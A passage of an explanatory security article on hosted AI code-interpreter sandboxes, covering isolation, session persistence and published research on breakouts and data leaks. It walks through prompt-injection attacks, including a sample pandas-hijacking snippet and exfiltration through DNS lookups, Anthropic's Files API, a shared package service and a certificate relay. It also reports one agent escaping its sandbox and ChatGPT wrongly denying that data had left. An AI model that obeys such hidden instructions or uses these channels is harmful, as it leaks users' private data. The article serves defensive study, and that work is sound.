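The provider also has to keep the code from breaking out of the session and reaching the host. How hard that is depends on what the code shares with the host.

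Consider what happens when Python opens `sales.csv`. Python can't read the disk by itself, so it makes a system call, which is a request to an operating-system kernel. The main kinds of sandbox handle this call differently:

- **Ordinary container.** The call goes to the host's operating-system kernel, which checks what the container may see and opens the file. Every container on the host uses this same kernel. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a flaw in one that the container can use may let the code take over the host.
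- **gVisor.** Google's open-source program gVisor intercepts the call and handles it in user space, meaning as an ordinary program outside the operating-system kernel. It has its own version of much of Linux. It still needs the host's kernel for some work, but it uses far fewer kinds of system call than an ordinary program could. To escape, an attacker would normally have to break gVisor and then find a flaw in what remains.
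- **Micro virtual machine.** The call goes to a separate operating-system kernel inside a small virtual machine. Even if the code takes over that kernel, it controls only the virtual machine. The virtual machine still shares the physical processor with the host, as well as the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. It also depends on a program that simulates devices such as a disk and a network card.

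Firecracker, which AWS developed, runs micro virtual machines. It leaves out most of the devices that a normal virtual machine simulates, such as a screen or a sound card. This gives an attacker less to exploit and lets a machine start in a fraction of a second, so a provider can give each session its own machine. E2B runs each sandbox in a separate Firecracker machine.

An ordinary container adds very little overhead. gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, and it lacks features that some programs need. A micro virtual machine needs memory for its own operating-system kernel. For code from strangers, gVisor or a micro virtual machine is still usually the better choice, because ordinary containers share the host's kernel, and one flaw in it could expose every customer on the host.

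A strong barrier does not help if services outside it give the code too much access, as Microsoft's internal services did in ChaosDB. A provider therefore needs to secure both the barrier and the network.

### What the providers document

Providers' descriptions of their isolation vary a lot, and Microsoft's is the clearest. Azure isolates each session with Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, so the code does not share an operating-system kernel with other customers' sessions.

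OpenAI calls its environment a container, which it defines as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". Containers and virtual machines are usually different things, and OpenAI does not name the technology it uses. Anthropic promises "full isolation from host system and other containers" but doesn't explain how it achieves this. Google Cloud mentions only a "fixed, isolated environment".

AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* refers to a "containerized environment". AWS is more specific about AgentCore Runtime, a related service that runs whole agents. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *It’s safe to close your laptop now* (2026), a copy of an AWS post, describes a separate micro virtual machine for each Runtime session. AWS may well use the same technology for the code interpreter, but a customer who needs to be certain would have to ask.

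The table covers the providers' hosted tools for developers. AWS's memory figure comes from its *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. "Not stated" means that the information is not in the provider's guide to the tool.

| Provider | Stated isolation | Default network access | Memory | Lifetime | Installing packages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI API | "Fully sandboxed virtual machine"; technology not stated | None | 1 GB by default; 4, 16 or 64 GB on request | Expires after 20 minutes without use | Possible if the developer allows a package site |
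| Anthropic API | Container; technology not stated | None, with no option to enable it | 5 GiB | Up to 30 days from creation | No |
| Google Cloud, Gemini API | "Fixed, isolated environment"; technology not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 30 seconds for each run; session lifetime not stated | No |
| Microsoft Azure dynamic sessions | Hyper-V boundary | None (2024 guide) | Not stated | Ends after 5 to 60 idle minutes, as the customer chooses (2024 guide); 220 seconds for each run | Common packages included; others not stated |
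| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | "Containerized environment"; technology not stated | Limited access to AWS services, including S3 | 8 GB | 15 minutes by default, up to 8 hours | Possible with internet access |

The package entry for AWS relies partly on Serverless' *AgentCore Code Interpreter for agents*, which describes downloading packages in Public mode. Installing a package also means running a stranger's code, so a developer who allows it should trust the session even less.

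The lifetimes are hard to compare because some run from the last use and others from the start. They also measure different things, since a session can outlast any single piece of code run in it. Anthropic's 30 days may seem surprisingly long to someone who expects a sandbox to disappear after each question. What survives in a reused container can matter for security.

The details in OpenAI's API guide, such as files disappearing after 20 minutes and sessions having no network access, don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can also run Python, but OpenAI chooses settings there that developers choose in the API, such as how much memory the container has and which sites it can reach.

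### Did the current user do this?

Jupyter's trust rules depend on this question. Suppose a supplier sent the shop owner the spreadsheet and hid a sentence in one cell telling any language model to leave late deliveries out of the totals. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and writes code that follows it, so the supplier has influenced the code for the chart the shop owner requested.

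One could still argue that the shop owner did this, because the owner chose the file and made the request. When someone runs a colleague's notebook without reading it, Jupyter accepts that as approval, though it may mean no more than the owner's request does.

A user who receives a colleague's notebook can read the code, or ask somebody else to check it, before running it. With a hosted interpreter, the user makes the request before the model has written any code, so there is nothing to check at that point. The same request may also produce different code the next day. Treating the request as approval of whatever code follows stretches Jupyter's idea of consent much too far, especially when the user doesn't know Python.

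OpenAI tells developers to review commands both before and after they run. Reviewing them beforehand is difficult with its hosted shell, because the commands and their output come back together in the response. OpenAI also lets developers run commands on their own systems, where they can inspect them first, but then they have to build their own sandbox.

Sometimes Claude writes code that nobody asked for. When a developer turns on the current versions of Anthropic's web search, Anthropic automatically sets up an interpreter, and Claude can write code to filter the results, even for a user who may have asked only for today's news. The code processes content from web pages, which could contain a prompt injection.

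In business automation, the user can be even further from the code. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft has added code interpreters to Azure Logic Apps, a service for automating business processes. Within one workflow, a model can take an instruction in ordinary language, write code in Python, JavaScript, C# or PowerShell, run it and return the result. If the workflow starts whenever an email arrives, the "current user" might be an employee who set it up months ago.

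Providers do keep some records of where files came from. In OpenAI's *Containers*, each file has a source, such as "user" or "assistant". This shows who put the file in the container but not who influenced its contents. The supplier's spreadsheet would count as the user's file and the misleading chart as the assistant's, with no record of the supplier.

Anthropic signs many of the images, videos and audio files that Claude produces, using a public standard called C2PA Content Credentials. Anyone can check this signature, unlike a notebook signature, which only the signer can check. It identifies Anthropic as the issuer and records that Claude "may have created or modified the file contents". The cautious wording is appropriate because Anthropic can't tell from the file alone how much of it came from the user, the model or someone else. The signature doesn't show that the file is accurate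 or safe to open, and a screenshot of a signed image doesn't keep it.

The sandbox can't correct the misleading chart either, however secure it is, because the code can leave out the late deliveries without using a forbidden file or connection. To find the omission, the shop owner would have to compare the result with the original data or look at the code.

An application still has to identify each user so that it can send their code to the right session. On Azure, the developer chooses an identifier for each session, which can be as simple as a user ID or conversation ID. Microsoft warns developers to treat this identifier as sensitive and to make sure that users can reach only their own sessions. This warning is clearer than Microsoft's earlier documentation of the `forwardingId` in Cosmos DB.

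A stranger who learns an Azure session identifier also needs a login token to use the session directly. But the application has such a token and may use it for all its customers. If it accepts an identifier from the browser without checking that it belongs to the customer who sent it, one customer can run code in another's session, with access to the files there. The Hyper-V boundary would not prevent this, because the application would have sent the code to the wrong session.

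## What persists between a model's calls to the interpreter?

Even if an application sends every customer's code to the right session, earlier code may have left things behind in that session. Jupyter users know a harmless version of this problem, in which a cell gives a different count because another cell deleted a column. In a code interpreter, a stranger's text may have influenced the earlier code, and the user may never have looked at that code.

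### Variables, files, packages and processes

Like variables, functions exist only in the Python process's memory, including any that code has redefined. Files and installed packages are on the container's disk. Code can also start a background process, which keeps running after the code that started it has finished. A fresh start can remove some of this and leave the rest:

| Session state | After a kernel restart | New request, same container | New container |
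| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variables and redefined functions | Lost | Kept if the Python process is still alive | Lost |
| Files | Kept | Kept | Lost, unless somebody copies them over |
| Installed packages | Kept, but code must import them again | Kept | Lost |
| Background processes | May survive if they run separately from the kernel | May still be running; OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise either way | Lost |

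ChatGPT's sandbox has a long-running Python process and a disk that code can change. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* concludes from the sandbox's running processes that a web server passes the model's code to a Jupyter kernel, and reports that files go in the folder `/mnt/data`. The software developer Simon Willison found that code in the sandbox can install Python and JavaScript packages through OpenAI's internal proxies, although it can't otherwise connect to the internet.

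### When a new request gets the old container

In automatic mode, OpenAI decides whether to reuse a container based on the conversation history, which an application normally sends to the model with each new question. If the history includes a call to the interpreter and the container from that call is still active, OpenAI runs the new code in that container. Otherwise it creates a new one. Developers who want to choose the container themselves can create one and put its ID in the request.

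Anthropic starts a new container for every request unless the application passes back the container ID from an earlier response. Passing back the ID restores the files, but it restores Python variables only in Anthropic's newer programmatic tool calling mode, which keeps a Python process alive between requests.

Leaving out the container ID can break a task halfway through. Anthropic sometimes pauses a long answer and lets the application continue it with another request. Without the ID, that request runs in a new container that lacks the files from the first half. If code is waiting for a tool's result, the API rejects a request that has no ID, according to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*.

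By default, therefore, an OpenAI session carries over and an Anthropic session starts empty. Anthropic's default is safer when files come from different people, and OpenAI's is more convenient for a long analysis. But an Anthropic container ID works for any request in the same workspace (a division of the developer's account), so an application that saved one ID and reused it for every customer would put them all in one container.

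### How long the session lasts and how long the data stays

When an OpenAI container has been idle for 20 minutes, OpenAI permanently discards its files and Python objects and keeps only a record of the container's details. Any operation on the container, even looking up its record, restarts the 20 minutes, so an application that checks on its containers every 15 minutes could accidentally keep them alive. Developers can also delete a container as soon as a task is finished.

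Anthropic saves a container's state after about five idle minutes and restores it if a request with the container's ID arrives within 30 days of the container's creation. *Class*, a reference page for Anthropic's Ruby library, attributes the persistence of variables between calls to a "gVisor checkpoint". gVisor can save the memory of running programs to disk and reload it later. This suggests that Anthropic also uses gVisor for isolation, which its guide doesn't mention, and that a function somebody changed could still be active three weeks later.

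Data can remain after a session ends. If an application never passes back a container ID, each Anthropic container serves only one request, but Anthropic may keep its contents for up to 30 days, and any files made available for download stay until someone deletes them. Using a new container for each request protects later tasks from leftover data but doesn't shorten how long that data is kept.

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider normally doesn't store their content. Such agreements don't cover Anthropic's code execution tool. OpenAI warns that features its agreement doesn't cover may still store application data, even for customers who have one.

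### A stranger's price list, then the payroll

Suppose the shop owner uses an application with OpenAI's automatic mode and uploads a price list from an unfamiliar supplier. The owner asks for the average price. A hidden cell tells any language model to run some "setup code" first, and the model does:

```
import pandas as pd

original = pd.read_csv

def read_csv(path, **options):
    table = original(path, **options)
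    table.to_csv("/tmp/copy.csv")
    return table

pd.read_csv = read_csv
```

This replaces the function that pandas, a Python library for tables, uses to load CSV files. The new version works as before but also saves a copy of every table. The owner gets the correct average and doesn't notice the copying.

Later in the same conversation, the owner uploads `payroll.csv` and asks for the total wage bill. OpenAI copies the file into the container automatically. The model writes `pd.read_csv("payroll.csv")`, as it would in any session, and the changed function receives every name, salary and bank account number in the file.

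The leftover function can read whatever the model's own code can read, including the session's other files and variables. Besides copying data, it could swap one bank account number for another before the model sees the table, or print a sentence that the model takes as a new instruction. A background process could also watch the folder and read the payroll as soon as it arrived, whether or not the model opened it.

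To steal the payroll, the supplier still has to get the copy out of the container, which has no network access by default. But Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way out of ChatGPT's sandbox that users could not see.

Restarting the kernel between the two uploads would restore the original function, because the change existed only in memory. But if the setup code had also left a file called `pandas.py` in the working folder, that file would survive the restart, and Python might load it instead of the real library. A new container would remove both the changed function and the file.

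If the owner replaces the container but continues the conversation, the hidden instruction may still be in the text that the model reads. The model could then follow it again and write the same function into the new container. The owner therefore needs a new conversation as well as a new container, and must leave the price list out of both.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) states that information from one session can influence a later one only through something that outlasts the first, such as a file or a stored memory. It adds that stored text may have no effect if the system never shows it to the model. A changed function is more dependable for an attacker, because Python runs it even if the model never receives it as input. *CIBER* (2026), a security test for code interpreters, lists this kind of persistence among an attacker's three main aims.

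### When custom GPTs shared one container

The shop owner put both files in the same conversation, but in early 2024 ChatGPT users could have the same problem with files in separate conversations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that each user had a single interpreter container, shared by ChatGPT and every custom GPT the user opened. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up with their own instructions and files, often for other people to use.

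*ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a test that needs no special skill. Rehberger uploaded a file to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then opened someone else's GPT and asked it to list the files in `/mnt/data`. The list included his file, and the GPT could read or overwrite it. Someone who analysed their personal finances in ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's GPT would have given that GPT access to the finance file.

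The people who built GPTs were at risk too. When a GPT used the interpreter, ChatGPT copied the GPT's private reference files into the shared container, where the user's other GPTs could read them.

OpenAI gave each user a separate container, which isolated customers from each other but not from the strangers whose GPTs they tried. Jupyter similarly lets all of a user's kernels run under one account, but Jupyter users don't normally open a stranger's program just by starting a chat.

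Rehberger reported the flaw in November 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but did not answer his later questions about progress, and he published after more than 90 days. By then, OpenAI had turned the interpreter off by default in new GPTs. Rehberger had recommended a separate container for every GPT session. According to his updated post, OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024.

There is no good evidence that GPTs still share files. In the forum thread *Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT*, one user tried and failed to reproduce the sharing, though a single failed attempt is weak evidence that it has stopped. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* covers a different flaw, in which containers from separate accounts could exchange data through an internal service.

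### What a fresh start costs

A provider could avoid the risks of leftover state by starting a new session for every piece of code, but the model would then have to repeat work. This is a bigger drawback than the price of machine time. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container after 1,550 free hours a month, with a minimum of five minutes. If the minimum applies to each new container, a thousand of them cost about $4.17.

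*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses and tests them with code. On a task about fake hotel reviews, the model made 1,213 errors when each run started fresh and 91 with a persistent Jupyter kernel. The fresh runs also took 2.7 times as long and needed 3.9 times as much text per round. But most of the errors came from undefined variables and conflicting definitions, so the model may have been writing code as though variables from earlier runs were still defined.

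May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, tested how much a model's expectations matter. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples in which Python variables either persisted or disappeared after each step. They then ran both kinds of copy under both conditions. In the main task, the model inspects items one by one and picks the most valuable set under a weight limit. The scores are fractions of the best possible value:

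| Trained with | Run with | Up to 80 tool calls per step | Up to 25 tool calls per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent variables | Persistent variables | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent variables | Fresh variables | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Fresh variables | Fresh variables | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Fresh variables | Persistent variables | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With 80 calls, a model that expected its variables to persist could rebuild its list of items within one step. It still did fairly well, but used 4.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). With 25 calls, it ran out of calls before the list was complete, lost the partial list and started again, so 96% of its inspections were repeats.

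In the bottom row, keeping the variables made things worse for a model that had not learned to use them. A larger model might adapt more easily. Still, a developer who switches from persistent to fresh sessions for safety should test the model again, especially if it learned with a stateful tool, as OpenAI's gpt-oss models did.

In *I-PTC*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that persistence helped larger models less. Their 240 tasks involve simulated services such as calendars and restaurant listings. When they reran the models' code cells in an empty session, 61% of the cells failed because they needed something from an earlier cell. On follow-up questions, their full system made 4 to 8 calls to the services, compared with 27 to 30 in fresh sessions.

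Persistence alone raised the success rate in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, and some of those gains could be due to chance. It didn't reduce token use. GPT-5.4 mini used about 129,000 tokens per task with persistent variables and 72,000 without. The full system used fewer tokens mostly because it let the model look up each tool's instructions only when it needed them.

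Mao and colleagues warn that old variables can cause errors, but argue that this matters less for a model than for a person, because the model can read all the code it ran, in order. This is a fair point about honest mistakes, and in the payroll example the changed function does appear in the conversation. But if the setup code had instead run a program hidden in an uploaded file, the conversation would show only the command that started it.

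Some tasks need a live process that keeps running between calls. In *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), a model that made a separate call for each step failed every such task, such as using a debugger or keeping a database session open. It passed every task whose state could be kept in a file, a database or a network port. Two of the failures produced no error message. In one, the model wrote its file to the wrong folder, and in the other the file was empty.

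Starting a fresh session for each task, instead of each call, avoids most of these drawbacks. The model can keep its variables while it works, and the application deletes the container afterwards. OpenAI advises developers to treat containers as temporary and store anything important on their own systems. Plain formats such as CSV are best for these saved files. OpenAI's interpreter also accepts Python's pickle format, but a pickle file can run code when a program loads it, and could carry leftovers from the old session into the new one.

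The application still has to decide when one task ends and another begins. The shop owner might well see the price list and the payroll as one task, doing the afternoon's accounts. To be safe, the application could start a new container and conversation whenever a file comes from a different source, but it would have to ask the owner where each file came from.

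## What have security researchers reached from inside hosted interpreters?

In the payroll example, a supplier's hidden instruction left a function in the container that copied every table the shop owner loaded. To get the copies, the supplier could try to break out of the container onto the provider's host, but it might be easier to send them out through a connection the provider allows. Becoming root in the container could help with either, but doesn't move any data by itself.

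Researchers have both broken out of hosted interpreters and leaked data from them, and many use "escape" for both. Code that runs on the host may be able to reach other customers or the provider's internal systems, whereas a leak exposes only what code in the interpreter could already read. A leak may still be just as harmful to the people whose data is exposed, such as employees listed in a payroll file.

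### Root in Copilot's container

In April 2025, Microsoft gave the business version of its assistant Copilot a Python sandbox with a Jupyter kernel. In *How we Rooted Copilot*, Bernard (2025) describes how the security company Eye Security explored it by asking Copilot to run commands. Copilot sometimes ran them and sometimes only explained what they would do. A small program in the container received each piece of code and handed it to Jupyter. In the request that Bernard shows, the message contained only the code.

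The researchers gained root rights using only an ordinary Copilot chat. The model's code ran under an ordinary account, but a script that kept Jupyter running had root rights. The script regularly looked for a helper program in several folders, one of which the ordinary account could change. The researchers put their own program in that folder, and the script ran it as root.

Bernard writes that root access gained them "Absolutely nothing!" Root's home folder was empty, the logs held nothing of interest, and the researchers found no known breakout method that still worked. The container also blocked outgoing traffic. On a shared JupyterHub machine, root can read everybody's files, but this container served one user, whose files the code could already read without root.

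Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate, which was too low for a reward. On 25 July 2025, 98 days after the report, it told Eye Security that it had fixed the flaw. The rating seems fair given what the researchers reached. Root access can be more serious when the container is less isolated, as in ChaosDB, where it let Wiz delete the firewall rules.

### From a Word document to the user's mailbox

Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data security company Rubrik, got much further with the same product in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026). Lahav also started by becoming root in the container, this time because the ordinary account could edit a startup script that ran as root. Root access was again of little direct use, because network traffic was still blocked and other users' sessions were still out of reach.

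Root access let Lahav watch the container's traffic, which showed that Copilot's interpreter runs on Azure's dynamic sessions. Anyone can rent these, so Lahav could study an identical sandbox without getting each command past Copilot, which refused code that seemed to be inspecting the environment it ran in.

Lahav escaped through a service that the container could reach but that ran outside it. The service belongs to Azure Container Runtime, which helps machines in a Kubernetes cluster start containers quickly. It ran as root on the node, the virtual machine underneath the container. It did not require a login or check the names in the requests it received. Lahav used these faults to write files on the node and then run programs there as root.

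Bernard had found that every known breakout was closed, and this one was new. As in ChaosDB, an internal service let anyone who could connect to it do too much. The breakout didn't depend on a flaw in the operating-system kernel that the container and the node shared.

"Sandbox escape" is accurate, since Lahav's code ran outside the container, but it did not reach other customers. Lahav looked for their containers on the node, found none, and concludes that Azure's isolation held. This would fit Microsoft's description of a Hyper-V boundary around each session, if that boundary surrounds the whole node. In that case, the code left the container but stayed inside the boundary that separates customers.

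The node's main value to an attacker was its internet connection. Microsoft had cut the container off from the internet but not the node beneath it, which needs the network to download software and communicate with Azure. From the node, Lahav could forward any document that a user uploaded for analysis. This access was limited because most of a user's mail, files and chats never pass through the interpreter.

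Lahav then realised that an attacker could also use the connection to send text back through the node and the container to Copilot, as though it were a program's output. The resulting attack, ChatMate, starts when a user gives Copilot a Word document with hidden instructions. These make Copilot run the attacker's code and treat the code's output as further requests. The attacker can then type requests and read Copilot's full answer to each until the conversation reaches its turn limit.

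Copilot carries out these requests with the user's access to Microsoft 365, including mail, calendar and chats, so the attacker never needs the user's password. The same is true of cross-site scripting on a notebook server. Breaking out of the container let the attacker send requests to Copilot, which already had permission to read the user's mail.

The public demonstration is slightly weaker evidence than a recording of a live attack. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws, so Lahav had to simulate the connection to the attacker, but the rest of the demonstration is real.

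Rubrik calls ChatMate the first publicly documented case of "remote prompt execution". Lahav acknowledges a similar attack, Reprompt, by the security company Varonis, which used Copilot's normal internet features to feed it a chain of instructions. Reprompt's public description doesn't show a person typing requests freely, but the control loop was much the same and didn't require a breakout. An attacker who can already exchange messages with the assistant may not need access to the host.

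Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the route to root on 19 March and the breakout in mid-April, and paid $48,000. The breakout is listed as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8. It also affected Azure Container Apps and some machines in Azure's Kubernetes service. On those, an attacker might have been able to take over the node without running code in a container, by exploiting a flaw that made an ordinary web application send requests of the attacker's choosing.

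### Uploading files to the attacker's Anthropic account

Claude's interpreter leaked data in 2025 without anyone gaining root or leaving the sandbox. Anthropic's code execution tool for developers has no internet access, but the interpreter in its Claude app had recently gained limited access. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of sites from which code can install software. The list also included `api.anthropic.com`, Anthropic's own API.

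Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Johann Rehberger used Anthropic's Files API to send a user's conversation from Claude's code interpreter to an attacker. The API lets customers upload files to their accounts, and the API key in the request determines which account receives them. In Rehberger's test, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. The instructions made Claude save the user's most recent conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's key, so the file appeared in the attacker's account.

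A single upload could be as large as 30 megabytes, and the network filter allowed it because the destination was on the list. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused many versions of the hidden instructions before Rehberger found another that worked.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. An hour later, the report was closed as out of scope because it was deemed to concern the safety of the model. Rehberger objected that the fault was in the default network settings: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October, Anthropic agreed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a mistake in its process.

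Anthropic's documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to strangers, and advised users to watch it and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. That is a lot to ask of someone who wants a summary, especially when the default setting sounds safe. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should limit Claude to communicating with the logged-in user's account, which would keep the destination available for legitimate use while preventing attackers from using it.

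The route still worked in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same kind of upload with files the user had given Cowork, and described the underlying flaw as known but unresolved. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, points out that Cowork limited outbound traffic to certain domains to guard against such theft.

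### Name lookups as a way out

A sandbox that blocks connections to websites may still leak data through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as `example.org` into numeric addresses. A program sends the name to a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it queries a server that the domain's owner controls.

Suppose the function in the payroll example looks up `salary-52000.attacker.example`. The attacker owns `attacker.example`, so the provider's resolver forwards the query, with the salary in it, to the attacker's server. The sandbox never connects to that server directly. The reply can contain a short message, so the attacker can also send commands this way.

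Check Point Research found that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary connections but allowed these lookups. The attack could start with a prompt that a user copied from a website, perhaps one that promised better answers or free premium features. It could also start with a custom GPT whose builder had hidden the instructions in it.

In one test, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name along with ChatGPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. No warning appeared, although users normally see the destination and have to approve it when a GPT sends data to an outside service.

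ChatGPT's denial was poor evidence, because it rested on the assumption that the sandbox couldn't send data out. The researchers also used the channel to run commands in the container without going through the model, so the model's safety checks did not apply. OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished installing a fix on 20 February 2026.

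The code interpreter in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore had the same weakness in its sandbox mode. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) demonstrated it with a spreadsheet containing instructions for the model. The resulting code took commands through DNS replies and sent out test files from the researchers' AWS storage, including invented customer records.

DNS is slow for this purpose. Each of BeyondTrust's lookups carried at most 60 characters of data, in an encoding that stores six bits per character:

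$$60 \times \frac{6}{8} = 45 \text{ bytes}.$$

A one-megabyte payroll would therefore take about 22,000 lookups, but one employee's name and salary would fit in one lookup. The limit matters less with a language model, because an attacker can have the model pick out or summarise the valuable parts first, as in the medical test.

BeyondTrust reports that AgentCore's interpreter runs in Firecracker micro virtual machines, which AWS's guide to the tool doesn't mention. It praises this isolation, which its researchers did not need to break.

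BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025, and AWS installed a first fix on 1 November. By 17 November AWS had withdrawn the fix because of "other factors". In December it decided to leave lookups open and change the documentation, which had promised "complete isolation with no external access". AWS gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

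AWS had argued that the interpreter was working as intended, because code needs DNS to use S3 storage. But using S3 only requires looking up S3's address, not arbitrary names on the internet. The fix suggests that AWS could allow S3 lookups and block others, even if doing so was harder than it first expected.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same channel independently and reported it on the day AWS told BeyondTrust that the first fix was no longer in place. It also examined the interpreter's credentials, which a metadata service inside each session supplies as temporary keys for the AWS role the customer has chosen. The code is meant to use that role, but an attacker with an open channel could copy the keys and use them elsewhere.

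With the default role in AWS's starter kit for AgentCore, those keys could give access to every file in the customer's S3 storage, all of its DynamoDB databases and every password in its secrets store, according to BeyondTrust. Unit 42 adds that customers often give a sandboxed interpreter rights that they would never give one with internet access. The word "sandbox" therefore probably made the leak worse by encouraging customers to grant more rights. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* describes how broad default permissions also let an attacker move from one AgentCore agent to a customer's others.

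AWS recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete control of the network, but they then have to set up their own DNS filter.

### A package service that ChatGPT accounts shared

ChatGPT's containers get Python packages through one of OpenAI's internal services. In *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (September 2026), Check Point Research showed that containers from separate accounts could use this service to exchange data. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) explains that any container could attach notes to an entry in the package store and read notes left by others. Embrace The Red had recommended separate containers for custom GPTs, but separate containers did not prevent this exchange.

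eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) describes an attack that first required planting an instruction in the victim's session. The attacker could then leave a task in the package store. The next time the victim asked ChatGPT something, ChatGPT also carried out the task with the victim's permissions and left the result for the attacker to collect.

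In one test, ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. The attacker could also get conversation history and files. The victim saw a normal answer, with only a small label beside it that appeared after ChatGPT had read the data. Check Point calls this a "coerced insider", according to TechRadar. The term fits because the attacker's own code never entered the victim's mailbox.

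OpenAI retired the package service. Check Point Research told medianet that it had demonstrated the weakness before the events that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It said both cases began with the same internal service. According to GitLab (2026), an AI agent in that incident escaped its sandbox through a flaw in a package proxy it was allowed to contact, and took datasets and cloud keys. In the Gmail test, the package service only stored notes, and the test did not require breaking out of a container.

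### When an approved server contacts the attacker

Vercel, which hosts web applications, rents out sandboxes with a more careful network filter. Customers list the domains that code may contact, and Vercel promises that "Everything else is denied by default." Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that the same list applies to DNS lookups, which should prevent the kind of leak found in ChatGPT and AgentCore.

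In October 2026, the security startup AIR found another way past the filter. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file computers use to prove their identity. The certificate could make that server send a request containing the stolen data to the attacker's server. The attacker needed to already have code or an agent running in the sandbox.

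The code stays in the sandbox and only the data leaves, although AIR's technology chief, Niv Hoffman, described this as an agent escaping the sandbox. Hoffman also said that the sandbox never communicated with the attacker's server, so everything looked normal from inside. That makes the flaw hard to fix, because Vercel can inspect a connection to an approved server but can't control what that server does afterwards.

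Vercel told AIR that it needed time to fix the flaw, and had not done so when Smalley reported the finding on 13 October. AIR had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. The risk presumably depends on which servers a customer has approved and how those servers handle certificates. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, last updated a month earlier, calls the filter "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration". The filter is still useful for that, but a list of approved domains gives less protection than it appears to.

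### Why most attackers didn't need the host

Only ChatMate involved running code outside the sandbox:

| Case | What the attacker needed first | Where the attacker's code ran | What the attacker could get | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot, Eye Security | A Copilot chat | Container, as root | Nothing new of value | After 98 days |
| Copilot, Rubrik | A document that the user uploads | Container, then the node | The user's Microsoft 365 data | After about two months |
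| Claude, Rehberger | A document that the user uploads | Container | Files and past conversations | Still open in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT, name lookups | A pasted prompt or a custom GPT | Container | Messages, files and the model's answers | By 20 February 2026 |
| ChatGPT, package service | A planted instruction | Container | Conversations, files and connected apps | OpenAI retired the service |
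| AgentCore, name lookups | A file with instructions, or other malicious code | Micro virtual machine | Whatever the customer's AWS role could read | After 226 days |
| Vercel Sandbox, AIR | Code in the sandbox | Micro virtual machine | Data and credentials in the sandbox | None by 13 October 2026 |

These cases show that strongly isolating the code gives little protection if the attacker wants the data inside. Vercel made this point when it offered $1 million to hackers who could defeat its sandbox, saying that code doesn't have to leave a virtual machine if it can find one network path that the designers overlooked. The cases can't show how often breakouts happen, because researchers publish their successes and because leaks are easier to test than breakouts, requiring only two accounts or a domain name.

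Most of the leaks used a path that was open for a good reason. Claude's users may need Anthropic's API, AgentCore's code needs to find S3, and ChatGPT's code needs packages. The filters checked the destination, but attackers could use the same destination, as they could use github.com in OpenAI's example. Checking the account as well, as Rehberger proposed, is therefore better than checking only the domain. It would not have helped against AIR's method, in which the approved server makes the harmful connection.

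The vendors' rewards don't reflect severity very well. The AgentCore leak, which AWS scored at 7.5 out of 10, earned its researcher a gift card, while ChatMate's breakout, scored at 8.8, earned $48,000. Microsoft had good reason to pay well for a flaw that reached several of its services. Still, a customer whose AWS role could open every stored password might have lost as much through DNS as a Copilot user would have through ChatMate.

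Providers and developers can reduce what an attacker could steal. Vercel can keep a credential outside the sandbox and add it to approved requests at the network boundary, much as OpenAI does with its placeholders. This doesn't protect the payroll, because the code has to read it.

Vercel's customers can also let code install its packages and then cut off the network completely before opening sensitive files. This should stop both name lookups and AIR's relay, but the code then can't use online services for the rest of the task. Copilot's container was already offline when Lahav found a way around the block through the node.

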